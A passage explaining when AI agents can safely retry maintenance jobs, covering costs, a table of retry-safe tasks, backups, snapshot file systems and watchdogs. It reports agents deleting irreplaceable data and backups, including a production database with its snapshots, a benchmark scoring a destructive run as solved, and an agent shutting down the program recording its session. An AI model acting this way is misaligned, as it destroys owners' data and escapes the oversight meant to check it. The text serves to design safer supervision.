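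The card also has to process everything the model reads. At the listed prices, the written tokens account for only about $0.33 of the $3.53, so most of the cost comes from input. At home, a scaffold that keeps the KV cache between steps avoids much of this input processing. A 4-bit model may also succeed less often, but each attempt would cost only about 15 cents in electricity on the 500-watt computer in the earlier example.

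Shorter jobs allow far more attempts. Kaya and colleagues' database trials took an average of 26 seconds on their laptop, so it could run about 3,300 a day. At that pace, even a 0.1% chance of irreversible failure per attempt would mean about three irreversible failures a day.

### Which upkeep tasks suit retries?

A job is safe to retry if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, or if the scaffold can restore the earlier state first. The common upkeep tasks differ a lot in this respect:

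| Job | Is it safe to retry? | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed service | Usually | Send it a test request |
| Download model weights | Yes | Compare the file's checksum with the published one |
| Change a configuration file | Yes, if a copy of the old one exists | Run the service's tests |
| Pay a bill | Only if the first payment certainly failed | Look at the account |
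| Replace a password or access key | Only while the old one still works | Log in with the new one |
| Delete files to free space | Only with a separate backup | No simple check |

Retrying a payment is dangerous because the agent may mistake a lost confirmation for a failed payment and pay the bill twice. Some payment services let the sender attach a unique reference so that they can ignore duplicates. An agent that handles credentials may lock itself out or reveal a key, and restoring a backup can't make a leaked key secret again.

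Deletion is risky because the agent has to judge what is worth keeping. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute, but the benchmark counted the run as solved.

### Backups and watchdogs

Backups lower q by making some otherwise irreversible failures reversible. If they could undo 95% of the failures counted in q, a q of 2% would fall to 0.1%. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts would then have a 78% chance of completing all 50 tasks, up from 0.85%.

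Kaya and colleagues tested this with a script that made 22 typical mistakes in four databases. A basic backup set up according to the vendors' instructions recovered all the protected data. This was an easy case, because nobody had added legitimate data between the backup and the mistake. In the trials with live agents, one database, Cassandra, needed no special preparation because by default it takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. Agents using the default settings destroyed protected data in 62 of 432 Cassandra trials, and the snapshots recovered it every time.

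Zhong and colleagues built a file system that takes snapshots as an agent works and shows it what each command has changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, they thought the changes were part of the task. The file system held those changes back until a person could review them, but an unattended agent would have no reviewer.

The agent must not have access to the backups. Kaya and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club together with its automatic snapshots. DataTalks.Club recovered the data only because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot. In their own tests, Kaya and colleagues gave agents a list of the tables that an application used and told them to remove everything else. The list left out the backup, and on three of the databases the agents permanently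 deleted it in more than 80% of trials.

A watchdog, the supervisor program that restarts a crashed model server, can also make retries safer. It can end an attempt that runs too long, restore a snapshot before the next one and run the final check itself, so that judging success doesn't depend on the model's own report. Restoring a snapshot gives each attempt a fresh start, as in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

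The watchdog can also limit the number of attempts and then call the owner. An agent with a 20% success rate fails 14 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so a limit of 14 rarely interrupts a job that the agent could do, and it stops the agent from working forever on one that it can't. If the agent has no owner, the watchdog has nobody to call. The watchdog should also run under an account that the agent can't control, so that the agent can't interfere with it. In one run that Rahman and colleagues audited, the agent shut down the program that was recording its session.
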